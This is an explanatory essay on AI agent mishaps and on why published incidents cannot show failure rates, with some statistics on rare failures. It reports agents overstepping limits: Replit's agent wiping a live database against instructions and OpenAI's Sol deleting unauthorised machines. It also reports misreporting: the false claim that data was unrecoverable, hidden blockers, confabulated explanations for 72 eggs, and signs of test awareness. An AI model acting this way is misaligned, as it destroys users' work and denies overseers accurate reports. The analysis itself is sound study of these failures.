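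OpenAI tests for harm of this kind in simulated workplaces, and found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. In one evaluation of mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, OpenAI reports that Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1.

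These are large improvements, but they are relative. An 89% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of tasks to 1.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.011%. The comparison also flatters Astra somewhat because Sol was a poor starting point. If Sol's rate is s, Astra's is 0.11s, and Fable 5.1's must be

0.11s / (1 − 0.747) ≈ 0.43s

So the rival model already caused fewer than half as many unintended outcomes as Sol did.

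Requiring confirmation and adding an automated review further improved the results of both OpenAI models. So these outside checks were still catching mistakes that the models did not avoid on their own.

An agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little work, so it also has to decide when to ask. According to OpenAI, Astra fills in routine gaps itself and waits for an answer when a decision is consequential. This policy is sensible, but following it takes practical common sense, because the agent has to recognise which decisions are consequential. Deleting a file, for example, may be routine or disastrous depending on whether anyone has a copy.

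In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

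This silence can keep the user from correcting a mistake. If an agent is asked to update a sales report and can't find the figures for March, it could estimate them from February and tell the user, who could then send the right file. If it doesn't mention the estimate, the user gets a report that looks finished and has no reason to check it. The agent has the information that the figures are missing, but it fails to act on the everyday fact that the person who asked for the report would want to know.

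In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed by the models' results on OpenAI's other alignment tests, most of which were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. One concern is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, which could make the workplace results look better than its conduct at work. Test awareness is a weaker explanation for the omissions, since a model trying to impress its testers would presumably have mentioned the missing file.

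### Four mishaps

One of the best-known accidents happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies.

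In messages Lemkin posted on X, the agent wrote that it had ignored his instructions and panicked when a query returned no data. It also told him the database couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

The agent could repeat the instruction afterwards, so it had the knowledge it needed but ran the command anyway. It said it had "panicked", as a person might after such a mistake, but that is poor evidence of the cause. Its false statement that the data could not be restored could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a more trusting user would have given up. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects users whether or not the agent's judgement improves.

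OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another deletion, found in a simulation based on the company's internal use of its agents. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

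This closely resembles the 2024 case in which an agent renamed a colleague. Both agents looked for something with a particular name, failed to find it and used something else. Sol can hardly have believed that machine 5 was machine 1. It had permission to delete three machines, but it ignored the obvious reason the user had named them, which was that the others might still be in use. Sol first failed to use what it knew, and then failed to stop, though a missing name is a strong reason to ask before deleting anything.

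The third case did far less damage. In November 2026 Matt Smith, who works at the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave his agent a photo of a shopping list. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that 72 eggs arrived at his house. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, but according to the agent, Smith placed the order himself.

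When Smith asked for an explanation, the agent said it could find no note about why it had chosen four cartons. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs on his list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent replied that it must have added the eggs without reason.

Only the first of these answers was based on anything the agent could check. The second was a guess that would have sounded convincing to anyone who had lost the list, and the third just fitted what Smith had said. So we can't tell from the exchange how the eggs got into the cart. The agent may have misread another item or confused this order with an earlier one. The number of eggs should have alerted it to the mistake, because almost anyone packing a household's shopping would hesitate over 72 eggs that weren't on the list. The agent surely knew that this is a lot of eggs but didn't use that knowledge,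 and Smith missed the mistake too.

Landymore also mentions a man who said that Muse, Meta's personal agent, had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. People who sell things online often give buyers an address, so the agent's action has some logic to it, but it seems to have missed the unstated constraint that the person who lives there should know someone is coming. Without the agent's instructions or its explanation, we can't rule out that the man had given it broader permission than he realised.

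### Why mishaps give no rate

Like the stories from the shops and the café, these cases can't show how often agents make senseless mistakes. The strong form of the claim, that scale brings sound judgement in action, predicts that such mistakes will become rarer, not that they will disappear. Testing it takes a count of failures and a count of tasks, and news reports supply neither. What they give is roughly

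published mishaps = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that someone publishes

Suppose the press reports 100 mishaps in a month. Agents might have done 10 million tasks and failed at one in 1,000, with the press reporting one failure in 100. Or they might have done 100 million tasks and failed at one in 100,000, with the press reporting one failure in ten. The agents in the second case would be 100 times more reliable, but the number of reported mishaps would be the same.

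People are also more likely to publish some kinds of mistake than others. A mistake involving seventy-two eggs makes a better story than a report with the wrong figures for March, and the report's reader may never notice the error. Databases of AI incidents that rely on press reports have the same bias. They are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but counting their entries is a poor way to estimate how common each kind is.

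A better method is to sample tasks without regard to whether they went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a similar approach, forecasting misaligned behaviour from simulated use of the model on internal Codex traffic, which comes from OpenAI's own staff. Such a forecast can give a rate because the number of tasks is known. However, the rate is for programmers at an AI company and may not apply to people who delegate everyday tasks such as grocery shopping.

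Even a well-chosen sample has trouble with rare failures. Suppose an agent completes 300 varied tasks without one serious mistake. If its true failure rate were p, and failures were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. In general, n trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. To show that serious mistakes happen less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to cover different tasks, since an agent that handles one shopping list correctly 300 times may still mishandle another.

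Detecting rare disasters would take far more tests than most studies can run. The Remote Labor Index, with 240 projects, is a good measure of how often agents succeed, but it could easily miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand jobs.

### How the rate can fall while the list grows

A failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks is excellent for a single user. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would expect one failure in about 27 years. But a service that handles a million tasks a day would have ten failures every day. If users publicised only one in a hundred of them, a new story would appear about every ten days.

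More reliable agents can therefore cause more accidents if people use them more. A service that handles 50,000 tasks a day and fails at one in 10,000 has five failures a day. If its failure rate falls by 90%, to one in 100,000, while its use grows to a million tasks a day, it has ten failures a day. Even with the 89% reduction that OpenAI measured, the total number of unintended outcomes would rise if use grew more than about ninefold (1 / 0.11 ≈ 9.1).

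A list of incidents also grows because nobody removes the old ones. The 2025 deletion will still be on the list when Replit's agent has little in common with the one that deleted the database. Both sides in the argument about common sense can therefore cite accurate evidence. Critics have a steady supply of new and ridiculous mistakes, and believers in scale have rising scores and falling failure rates.

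Falling failure rates don't guarantee less total harm, because harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. An agent with access to a bank account or a live database can do more damage than one that only suggests a shopping list. As agents improve, people give them more access and check their work less. Someone who has seen an agent get hundreds of orders right will probably stop reading the cart before paying, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.
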